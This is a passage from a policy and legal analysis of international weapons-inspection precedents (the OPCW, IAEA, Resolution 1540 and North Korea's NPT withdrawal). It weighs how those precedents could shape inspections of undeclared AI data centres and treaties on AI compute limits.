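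Russia and Syria called the OPCW politicized. India objected that the 2018 decision gave the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers", according to Synergia Foundation's *OPCW*. That November, members approved money for the team but could not agree on a final document at their five-yearly review of the convention. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, considers the team a step in the right direction that also caused political damage. Some of that damage was probably unavoidable, since Russia had already rejected similar findings from the joint mechanism. But the dispute had moved into an organization that also has to inspect chemical plants around the world.

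A delegated mandate can also leave an agency working under two sets of rules. The OPCW's usual duty to limit intrusion was hard to reconcile with Resolution 2118, which opened every site in Syria to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear work, but in August 1991 the Council forbade Iraq almost all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The Council's orders take priority, but the agency's other members may still worry that it will come to expect the same access from them. The OPCW's Executive Council tried to reassure them by stating that its 2013 decision on Syria set no precedent.

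### Whether the OPCW exceeded its treaty

Russia argues that the 2018 decision was unlawful because the convention gives no part of the OPCW the power to assign blame, and members could add that power only by amending the treaty. Russia also regards attribution as part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states. It was still making the argument in October 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

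Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, agrees that the OPCW went too far but rejects part of Russia's case. He accepts that identifying an attacker is not coercion and so does not belong to the Security Council alone. His main objection is that the OPCW verifies whether states possess chemical weapons, while attribution concerns what a state did in a war. He argues that the conference could perhaps have created its own investigative body, but could not assign attribution to the organization's technical staff. He doubts that investigators can attribute attacks without the Council's power to compel access.

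The first objection is weak. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their possession, and its rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report any information that might identify a weapon's origin. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) cites those rules and uses similar wording to define the new task. Under the convention, the staff also carry out functions that the conference delegates to them, although Orakhelashvili reads this provision narrowly.

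His point about access is stronger. Resolution 2118 gave the team a good legal claim to enter Syria, but Syria ignored it, and in most other countries the team would not have that claim. The decision was probably lawful, though no court has ruled on it and the members who voted against it have not changed their minds.

### An AI agency would have to exist first

The Council was able to send the IAEA to Iraq within six weeks and the OPCW to Syria within four days because both agencies already had inspectors. In 1991 no agency existed for biological weapons or missiles, so the Council had to build UNSCOM. If an AI crisis persuaded the Council to order inspections now, it would again have no existing agency to send and would have to build an inspection body.

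States could begin with a modest treaty agency that kept a register of large data centres, trained inspectors and developed the trusted computers needed to check chip logs. In an emergency, the Council could then order a state to open all its data centres to that agency. This would work only if no permanent member objected. Russia, for example, allowed the Syrian mission because it had helped negotiate the plan, but turned against the joint mechanism after it blamed Russia's ally.

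The treaty would also have to be useful without the Council. An AI agency limited to declared data centres could end up counting chips in one building with no right to enter the next, a position similar to the IAEA's in Iraq after 1998. It would need its own transport and secure equipment so that it did not have to leave whenever another body did. Handling Council mandates through a separate unit, as Blix did, might help its routine inspectors keep other governments' trust. The unit could also limit how many people saw a developer's code or model, which would be as sensitive as the bomb designs in Iraq.

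The founders could avoid a dispute like the one over the OPCW by stating in the treaty that the agency may accept tasks from the Council and may name violators by a two-thirds vote. That would make the agency stronger in a crisis but harder to create, because governments would have to accept that others could later widen its work without their consent.

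## Binding states that do not consent: Resolution 1540, holdouts and withdrawal

A holdout, meaning a state that stays outside a treaty or leaves it, may lawfully do what the treaty's members have promised not to do. It must still obey binding Security Council decisions, because it agreed to do so when it joined the UN. The Council has mostly used this power against one country at a time, but in 2004 it imposed duties on every state through Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That resolution is the closest existing model for a worldwide duty on AI.

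### What Resolution 1540 requires

The main weapons treaties were poorly suited to stopping terrorists and smugglers because, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2025), they do not cover individuals and sub-state groups. In early 2004 Pakistan admitted that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its nuclear weapons work, was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to Libya and North Korea. According to RFE/RL, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, still argued that existing treaties prescribed the necessary laws. He was partly right, because the conventions on chemical and biological weapons require their members to outlaw those weapons at home. But the conventions do not bind non-members, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no similar requirement for domestic laws.

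France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored a resolution to fill the gap, according to the UN Security Council (2004). The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) found that the spread of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security, and it imposed three duties under Chapter VII:

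- States must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain or use the weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use them, or to help or finance anyone who does.
- They must control the relevant materials on their own territory, which means accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

A "non-state actor" is any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so the term can cover a company as well as a terrorist group.

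The resolution gives governments wide discretion. Their laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council did not define either word, and it only encouraged states to list the items they control. It also stated that nothing in the resolution alters states' rights and duties under the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons conventions. A state outside the NPT therefore does not have to join it or give up its own weapons.

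### A committee without inspectors

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to report on how well states were carrying out the resolution. The resolution "calls upon" states to send the Committee a first report within six months. Lawyers generally read "decides" as creating a legal duty and "calls upon" as not creating one (Mutalov, 2025, *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*). States therefore have a clear duty to control the materials but a much weaker one to tell the Committee how they do it.

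A group of experts helps the Committee record each state's laws and controls in a table called a matrix. The Committee also trains officials and connects governments that need help with others that can provide it. The resolution gives the Committee no power to enter a country or to punish one.

The Council created the Committee for no more than two years but has kept renewing it. The latest renewal, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2663 (2022)* (2022), was unanimous and runs until 30 November 2032. The Committee must complete a comprehensive review of implementation before December 2027, according to the United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)* (2022), and another before the next renewal.

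By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report and 157 had named a national contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). That is a high response rate for a request that most lawyers would call voluntary, but it mainly shows that states filed paperwork. The Committee's 2016 review worked with 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each UN member. An entry in a matrix can show that a state has a law on smuggling, but not that its customs officers enforce it.

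States have been slow even to pass laws and file reports. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control laws. The Council had made export controls compulsory 22 years earlier. Liberia last submitted a national report in 2013. Many Council members attribute the gaps to a lack of money and expertise, which is probably right for most poorer states. But the Committee has no inspectors to determine whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply.

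Council members can also hold up the Committee's work, because it acts only when no member objects. In 2025 its members rejected six revisions of its annual work programme. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Russia wanted the experts under strict direction, while the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept them from attending regional meetings. The Committee adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft. The British diplomat Laura Navalta told UNODA that the draft had deliberately avoided areas of disagreement.

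### Whether the Council may make law for every state

The Tadić judges upheld a measure limited to one region at war. Resolution 1540 has no such limit, and neither does Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to require every state to act against terrorist financing. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, argues that the Council had previously tied even its most unusual measures, such as running territories and creating tribunals, to a particular conflict. Resolution 1373 was the first to create general and abstract duties.

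The American lawyer Paul Szasz welcomed the change in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). He argued that the Council's new tool would be useful if used prudently, because ordinary treaty-making was too slow for urgent problems. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Talmon pointed out that this broke sharply with the accepted view that the world has no international legislature. He accepted that the Council could make general rules, but only to keep the peace and only as far as the threat required.

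Several governments objected to Resolution 1540. India and Pakistan said that the Council had no right to make UN members pass domestic laws on any subject, as Varadarajan reported in *India, Pak join forces against US move on N-proliferation* (2004). Iran questioned whether the draft was consistent with the UN Charter, according to the *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*. Munir Akram, Pakistan's UN ambassador, said that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should not oversee other states' weapons. The United Kingdom replied that the resolution was a cooperative way to strengthen treaties, not legislation.

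Pakistan held a Council seat that year and voted for the resolution anyway. Pakistan's Mission to the UN explained that the sponsors had revised the draft three times and had assured Pakistan that the resolution filled a gap in the law and let each state decide the content of its own legislation.

The legal case for the Council's power to bind states that do not consent is fairly strong. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, argue that nothing in Article 39 limits a "threat to the peace" to a particular country or dispute, and that a worldwide threat may require a worldwide response. They also say that concerns about Resolution 1540 were mostly about whether the Council should act this way, not whether it could. That understates the objections from India and Pakistan, which denied that the Council had the right to do so at all. Wood and Sthoeger's better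 evidence is that the Council has since repeatedly reaffirmed the resolution and nearly every state is trying to comply.

Even a critic of Council legislation accepts that Resolution 1540 is binding. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has acquired a general power to legislate, but concludes that its existing legislative resolutions remain valid. Wang also finds that the Council learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided new resolutions of this kind over the past decade.

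A general resolution on AI would therefore probably be lawful if the Council first found that AI threatened the peace. Getting governments to accept it would be harder. Pakistan supported Resolution 1540 partly because states could write their own laws, and a resolution that sent inspectors into every country would remove much of that freedom. Wood and Sthoeger warn that states may stop obeying the Council if it appears to act routinely as a world legislator.

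### States that never joined

Nearly every state has joined the NPT, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel has them too. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel signed it but did not ratify it. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has joined neither treaty. These holdouts are few, but they include several of the states whose weapons most concern their neighbours. An AI treaty could have the same problem if the governments with the most advanced programmes saw the least reason to join.

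The Security Council has not used its binding powers to bring Israel, India or Pakistan into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Council called upon Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, it urged both to join the NPT. None of the three complied. Resolution 1540 binds all three, but only requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors.

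The Chemical Weapons Convention puts some economic pressure on holdouts by barring its members from trading certain chemicals with them. An AI treaty could similarly bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members, which would give countries that import their chips a reason to join. But the convention's trade restrictions did not persuade Syria, which joined only under the threat of air strikes.

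### How North Korea left the NPT

A state can usually leave a treaty it has joined. Under Article X of the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. Leaving also ends the IAEA's comprehensive inspections, because the safeguards agreement that authorizes them lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT.

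North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but took more than six years to conclude its safeguards agreement, although the treaty allows only eighteen months. When it declared its nuclear material in 1992, IAEA inspectors found that the declaration did not match their evidence about its plutonium. The agency asked for a special inspection, a visit outside the normal routine, and North Korea refused. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors gave it a last chance to open two more sites.

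North Korea instead announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. It blamed military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and what it called the Board's unjust resolution. Mutalov finds neither reason convincing, because the exercises were unrelated to the treaty's subject and the Board was responding to North Korea's own breaches. But Article X lets the departing state decide whether its reasons are good enough, and lawyers disagree about whether others may overrule it.

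The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which only "called upon" North Korea to reconsider and to honour its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect. Under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States the following year, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for new reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for about eight years.

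The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. In January 2003 it cancelled the suspension of its withdrawal and claimed to need only one more day's notice, since 89 days had already passed in 1993. Most lawyers rejected this claim, but their objection did not change the outcome. The Council expressed concern but imposed no sanctions, to leave room for diplomacy.

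North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and within five days the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT. It also decided that North Korea must follow the treaty's rules and its old safeguards agreement, and must give the IAEA more access than that agreement required. The Council thus reimposed by order most of the duties that North Korea had tried to escape by leaving the treaty.

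North Korea has never complied. IAEA inspectors returned in 2007, but under a new agreement North Korea had negotiated with five other governments, and they left when that agreement broke down in 2009. North Korea has admitted inspectors only under deals it had made, never because the Council ordered it to. Sanctions made refusing harder, but North Korea endured them and kept its weapons.

In 2009 the Council tried to prepare for the next withdrawal from the NPT. In Resolution 1887 it promised to consider without delay any notice that a state was leaving. It also encouraged states that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer left the treaty. No other state has left, so nobody has tested either measure.

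### Leaving an AI agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states might leave an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed but some less advanced countries have not. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out when the signatories could safely relax the cap. If they did not accept the organization's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

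A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began building, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

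This reasoning protects the state that wants to leave better than the states that stay. A member with large data centres could prepare a forbidden training run during the notice period without building anything new, then start it the day after leaving. Four months would give the others little time to respond. The agreement should at least let inspectors keep full access until the withdrawal takes effect. It could also require a departing state to return or switch off chips it bought under the agreement, much as Resolution 1887 suggests for nuclear equipment. Finke notes that some researchers have proposed a technical version, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down.

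Another option is to omit the withdrawal clause. Finke would prefer this if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, partly because of how states have used the clauses in the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the members intended to allow withdrawal. But governments may refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave, especially when AI is changing so quickly. Those that did join could still break it, as North Korea broke the NPT while still a member.

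### Extending Resolution 1540 to AI

Two researchers have proposed avoiding holdouts by extending Resolution 1540. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the resolution already covers some AI, because it defines "means of delivery" to include unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An autonomous drone built to spread nerve agent would qualify. Most AI has many uses and would not qualify, so Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of such weapons.

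Nicolini replies in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that AI only improves delivery systems and is not one itself. Nicolini is mainly concerned with AI-enabled weapons in their own right, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which may have selected and attacked targets on its own in Libya in 2020. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 or write a separate resolution on new technologies. Amending it would build on duties states already understand, but might stretch the resolution beyond its purpose. A new resolution would fit AI better but could take years to negotiate.

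Nicolini probably reads the existing text too narrowly. The resolution also covers "related materials", which it defines to include technology that could help someone design the banned weapons and that is covered by a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. If a government put an AI model that can design pathogens on its control list, it could argue that the resolution already requires it to secure the model. But governments that listed nothing would have no such duty, and the resolution would still not cover models that are dangerous for other reasons.

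The Committee has not adopted either proposal. UNODA helped launch a British research initiative on new technologies and the resolution, according to *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025). It has also proposed an AI tool to help officials identify controlled goods. Governments can discuss a wider scope for the resolution at the 2027 review, though only the Council could change it.

Resolution 1540 may be more relevant to frontier AI for its method than for its subject matter. It requires governments to control what private actors do, and private companies develop most of the leading AI models. A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs, protect advanced models from theft and control chip exports. No country could avoid these duties by staying outside a treaty, so developers would have less reason to move to a country with no rules.

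Under such a resolution, the Council would still depend on what governments chose to report. It could add inspectors, as it did for Iraq, unless a permanent member vetoed them. But North Korea's refusal shows that an order for access may achieve little without a deal.

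## What inspectors may see: imposed access and negotiated access

In Iraq, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any place at any time. Treaties usually give narrower rights, because the governments that negotiate them know the inspectors may visit their own sites. Those governments can restrict the reasons for a visit, require advance notice, or keep the right to cover sensitive equipment.

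| | Who starts it | Notice | Who can stop it | What the state may shield | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq inspections | The inspectors | None | Only the Security Council, in law | Nothing at first; later deals protected some sites | Hundreds, with repeated obstruction |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | 12 hours before the team lands | Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | None |
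| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site | Nobody, but the state can offer alternatives at some places | Commercial secrets and sensitive nuclear information | Regular |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | No fixed period; talks come first | The state can withhold agreement, though the IAEA's Board can demand action | Whatever the two sides agree | Rare |
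| Test-ban inspection | Any member state | 24 hours before the team lands | Fails without 30 of 51 Executive Council votes | National security information and unrelated secrets | None; the treaty is not in force |

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the Iraqi standard. Under Article IX, as published by the OPCW, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, anywhere on another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours, three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. A permanent member of the Security Council therefore cannot block an inspection on its own.

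Under the timetable in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, inspectors may still wait days to get in. The suspected state gets twelve hours' notice before the team lands. From the landing, it has up to 24 hours to dispute the boundary of the site and up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors there. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. The state must let the team inside within 108 hours of the landing, so it could have five days' warning, including the initial notice. The inspection can then last no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

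The exits must be watched during the wait. Within twelve hours of the team's landing, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over the monitoring when they arrive. They can inspect departing trucks, but not people or their private cars. That is a reasonable compromise for chemical weapons, since a production line is too large to carry out by hand.

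Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets a state shield secrets while still giving them enough access to check compliance. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample tests to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. But if it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is not part of a violation.

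### Why no government has requested one

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organization's inspectors still train for one. Some members have not made basic arrangements for an inspection. In May 2025, 51 had not named the entry points where a team could arrive, and 20 had given no usable information about visas.

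These gaps could delay an inspection, but they do not explain why nobody has asked for one. A lack of suspicion does not explain it either. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the convention at its base in Guantánamo Bay. After the 2018 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered how a government might use the procedure, which it called "uncharted territory".

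In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. This is only a partial explanation, because Russia could not have vetoed an inspection of Syria, only made it politically harder to request one.

The procedure itself probably also deters governments. The accuser must provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing after five days' warning, the accused state can say that they have cleared it. The Executive Council can also consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request.

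Governments have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. The convention lets a member ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to reply. France took part in a joint request of this kind in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The OPCW has also sent special missions, none of which was a challenge inspection, to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals.

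### Access to nuclear sites

Most safeguards agreements with the IAEA follow a model from 1972, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. On a routine inspection, the agency's staff may examine the state's records and visit only agreed "strategic points". They usually give 24 hours' to a week's notice, but they can make some visits unannounced.

If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspections do not. It must first consult the state, and any additional access must be "in agreement with the State". A state that objects can use a dispute procedure, but the agency's Board of Governors can still demand action it considers essential and urgent. The model agreement sets no deadline for letting inspectors in. The agency has rarely used this power, and North Korea refused its request in 1993.

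The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives the IAEA complementary access, the right to visit places beyond declared nuclear material sites. The IAEA starts these visits itself, so no government has to accuse another. It gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

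In return, the protocol limits the purpose of visits. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It can make selective visits to declared sites to look for undeclared activity. Elsewhere, it generally needs a specific question to resolve and must usually let the state explain first. At a place the state has never declared, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples, such as air, soil or swabs from surfaces. A state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them some other way, such as by offering an adjacent location.

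These rights may not be enough for a serious investigation. In September 2005 the IAEA told its Board that Iran needed to go beyond its safeguards agreement and the protocol, including by giving access to individuals and purchasing documents. Inspectors in Iraq had the right to similar access from the start.

At the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. But the five could choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, while most other states had to accept them all. The five members' protocols are therefore a weak precedent for inspecting the most powerful states on the same terms as other states.

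### The test-ban treaty's vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. Any member could request an inspection, based on data from the treaty's worldwide network of sensors or on its own intelligence. Under Article IV, the inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council.

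This reverses the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 members could stop an inspection by abstaining. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice. A government that hosts frontier AI developers might well persuade 22 trading partners to abstain, but would find it much harder to get three-quarters of a council to call a reasonable request abusive. Neither rule includes a veto, but the test-ban rule would give a powerful state a good chance of avoiding inspection.

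The treaty text published by the CTBTO, the test-ban organization, also gives the suspected state 72 hours to explain itself. An approved inspection could last 60 days, and inspectors could ask for another 70, although a majority of the Council could end the inspection after their first progress report. The slow start and long stay suit a search for an underground explosion, which can leave traces for weeks, but would suit a search of computer records much less well.

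### Rights on paper and access in practice

Iraq often kept inspectors waiting outside buildings they had the right to enter, and Syria shut out some OPCW investigators despite Resolution 2118. Syria's new authorities have been more cooperative, although the inspectors' legal rights had not grown. The OPCW reported that in November 2025 and January 2026, teams visited eight undeclared locations with Syrian officials and took 15 samples at three of them.

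By contrast, inspectors regularly use the much narrower right to visit declared chemical plants. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to industry in every member state, and the OPCW planned 200 such inspections for 2025. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the convention and admit inspectors to their plants. According to a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, inspectors first receive a briefing of up to three hours. They then get unimpeded access within their mandate and any agreement covering the plant, and they can ask questions and examine records.

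Governments probably accept these visits because a visit is not an accusation and competitors abroad face the same rules. The same reciprocity led the United States and the Soviet Union to accept more intrusive inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

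But states grant routine access more readily partly because it threatens them less. Regular visits to declared sites can miss what a state has not declared, as happened at Tuwaitha before 1991.

### The Uppsala study

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for broader patterns in a database at Sweden's Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors checked compliance in 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international institution did so in 47 per cent. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

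Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) used the same 99 mechanisms in *Who Watches?*, though they counted 31 agreements. They found that institutions handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when states distrust each other.

That is plausible, but 13 cases is a small sample. The database also records what governments wrote into treaties, not how well those terms worked, so a right that nobody has used counts as much as one that inspectors use every week.

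Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral inspectorate for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI labs, and would prepare an international body for later. The data fit both proposals, because the main finding is that the number of parties to an agreement largely determines who inspects. If China and the United States made a two-party deal on AI, most precedents would favour letting them inspect each other.

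The study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues describes an automatic trigger for inspections. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with anything companies chose to share. Signs of unexplained computing would start an inspection, even if no government was willing to make an accusation.

This would remove the main obstacle to challenge inspections. Complementary access is a partial precedent, since the IAEA can act without an accuser, whereas the test-ban treaty's sensors can only supply evidence to a government that decides to request an inspection. But somebody would still have to define an anomaly, and a low threshold would send inspectors to many innocent sites. Governments would argue about that threshold while writing the treaty, which is probably better than doing so during a crisis. The rules should also treat a sudden loss of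 data as an anomaly, or a state could avoid inspection by disconnecting its sensors.

### The first 48 hours at an undeclared data centre

Suppose satellite images and electricity records suggest a warehouse holds 20,000 frontier AI chips that the host government never declared. An AI agency wants to know whether the chips are there and whether anyone has used them for a forbidden training run. Its options in the 48 hours after it or a member state first asked for access would depend on which existing rules it had copied.

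If the rules imposed on Iraq applied to AI, inspectors already in the country could arrive at a data centre without warning. They could count the chips, copy the logs and interview the staff on the first day, and start rerunning a sample of the recorded jobs on the second day. A government that ignored its obligations could still refuse to let them in.

In a challenge inspection, the team could land after about 12 hours. The state would have to start recording departing vehicles by hour 24 and bring the inspectors to the site by hour 48, but it could keep them outside until hour 120. If the state had declared the warehouse, the inspectors would normally be inside by about hour 39 under the chemical rules. They could therefore wait longer at an undeclared site, even though they would have more reason to suspect it.

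Complementary access would let inspectors visit the warehouse with 24 hours' notice, but at first they could only do the equivalent of taking environmental samples. For a data centre, that might mean measuring heat or electricity use from outside. If the chips were instead in an undeclared building on the campus of a declared data centre, inspectors already working there could ask to see the building with two hours' notice.

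A special inspection would begin with talks that could easily last longer than the 48 hours. Under the test-ban rules, the state would still have a day to explain itself when the 48 hours ended, and inspectors would not yet have set out.

How much these delays mattered would depend on what the inspectors were looking for. Moving 20,000 chips takes many trucks, which satellites or inspectors at the gate might see, and the electricity company would still have its records. Inspectors might therefore be able to establish that the data centre existed even under the slower rules. But the operator could delete its logs before the inspectors got in, and an employee could walk out with a copy of the model, since the chemical rules do not allow inspectors to search people.

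An AI treaty could reduce this risk without giving inspectors immediate entry. It could require operators to preserve their logs as soon as they are notified of an inspection, and to send a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs that would reveal later changes. It could also let inspectors attach power sensors outside the building as soon as they arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors monitor a site's exits and take samples around its perimeter while the parties are still negotiating entry.

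### Protecting model weights and customer data

Inspection could also harm an honest operator. A rival that obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without paying to develop it. A data centre may hold the private information of hundreds of customers who have no connection to the suspected training run.

The managed access rules for chemical plants would not transfer easily to data centres. Chemical inspectors can usually work with a plant's computers logged off, but data centre inspectors would need to check the computers themselves. The rule that limits chemical tests to the presence or absence of banned substances is more useful. Similarly, a trusted computer inside the data centre could compare the logs with a rerun of selected jobs and report only whether they matched, so the model weights would never have to leave the building.

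Baker and colleagues describe devices that, with further development, could reveal less than a full copy of the logs would. Sensors could measure the chips' power use to check whether the declared work accounts for it. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips to check for undeclared work. The taps would give stronger evidence but handle far more sensitive information, so both sides would have to examine the devices before trusting them.

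Limiting the inspection to large jobs would protect most customers. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors could begin with a list of the size and duration of each job under a code number, then ask about the few large enough to matter. A cheat could split one training run among many code numbers, so inspectors would also need to check a random sample of the smaller jobs.

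*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that operators give a central authority lists of their chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, much as states report nuclear material to the IAEA. The authority would need to keep these lists confidential. Inspectors could use them to notice missing chips, and might trace a chip found in an undeclared warehouse to its last declared owner. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now because no international body can require operators to provide the lists.

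A state could still limit access on legal grounds. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments take account of constitutional property rights and protections against searches, so an American company might insist on a warrant under a similar AI treaty. But a state may not use this provision to hide a violation, and if it withholds access, it must offer another way to resolve the suspicion.

The agency would also have to decide whom to send. The chemical rules bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team, which reduces the risk of spying. If the United States requested an inspection in China, the same rule would exclude American and Chinese inspectors, although those two countries have most of the people who know how a frontier data centre works. The agency would need to train specialists from other countries and persuade them to stay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues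 estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

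## Why Council-created inspection does not reach the leading AI states

The Security Council ordered Iraq, Syria and North Korea to admit inspectors, and none of the three had a veto. The two countries that lead in frontier AI do. The case for thinking that the Council cannot inspect them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China.
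2. Both are permanent members of the Council.
3. Creating an inspectorate that can enter a state without its agreement is a substantive decision, so any permanent member can veto it.
4. A permanent member will not let the Council impose inspections on it against its will.
5. The Council therefore cannot impose inspection on the United States or China.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise is a fact and the third follows from the Charter's voting rules, but the other two need qualifying.

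### The voting arithmetic

A substantive resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so who votes no can matter more than how many do.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda tribunal, 1994 | 13 | 1 (Rwanda) | 1 (China) | Adopted |
| Renewal of the North Korea panel, 2024 | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) | Defeated |
| AI inspectorate opposed only by the United States (hypothetical) | 14 | 1 | 0 | Defeated |
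| AI inspectorate on which China and the United States abstain (hypothetical) | 9 | 0 | 6 | Adopted |

The Rwanda and North Korea votes had the same count, but one resolution passed and the other failed. In the last example, China and the United States would have to obey a resolution they had not voted for, but only because both had chosen not to veto it.

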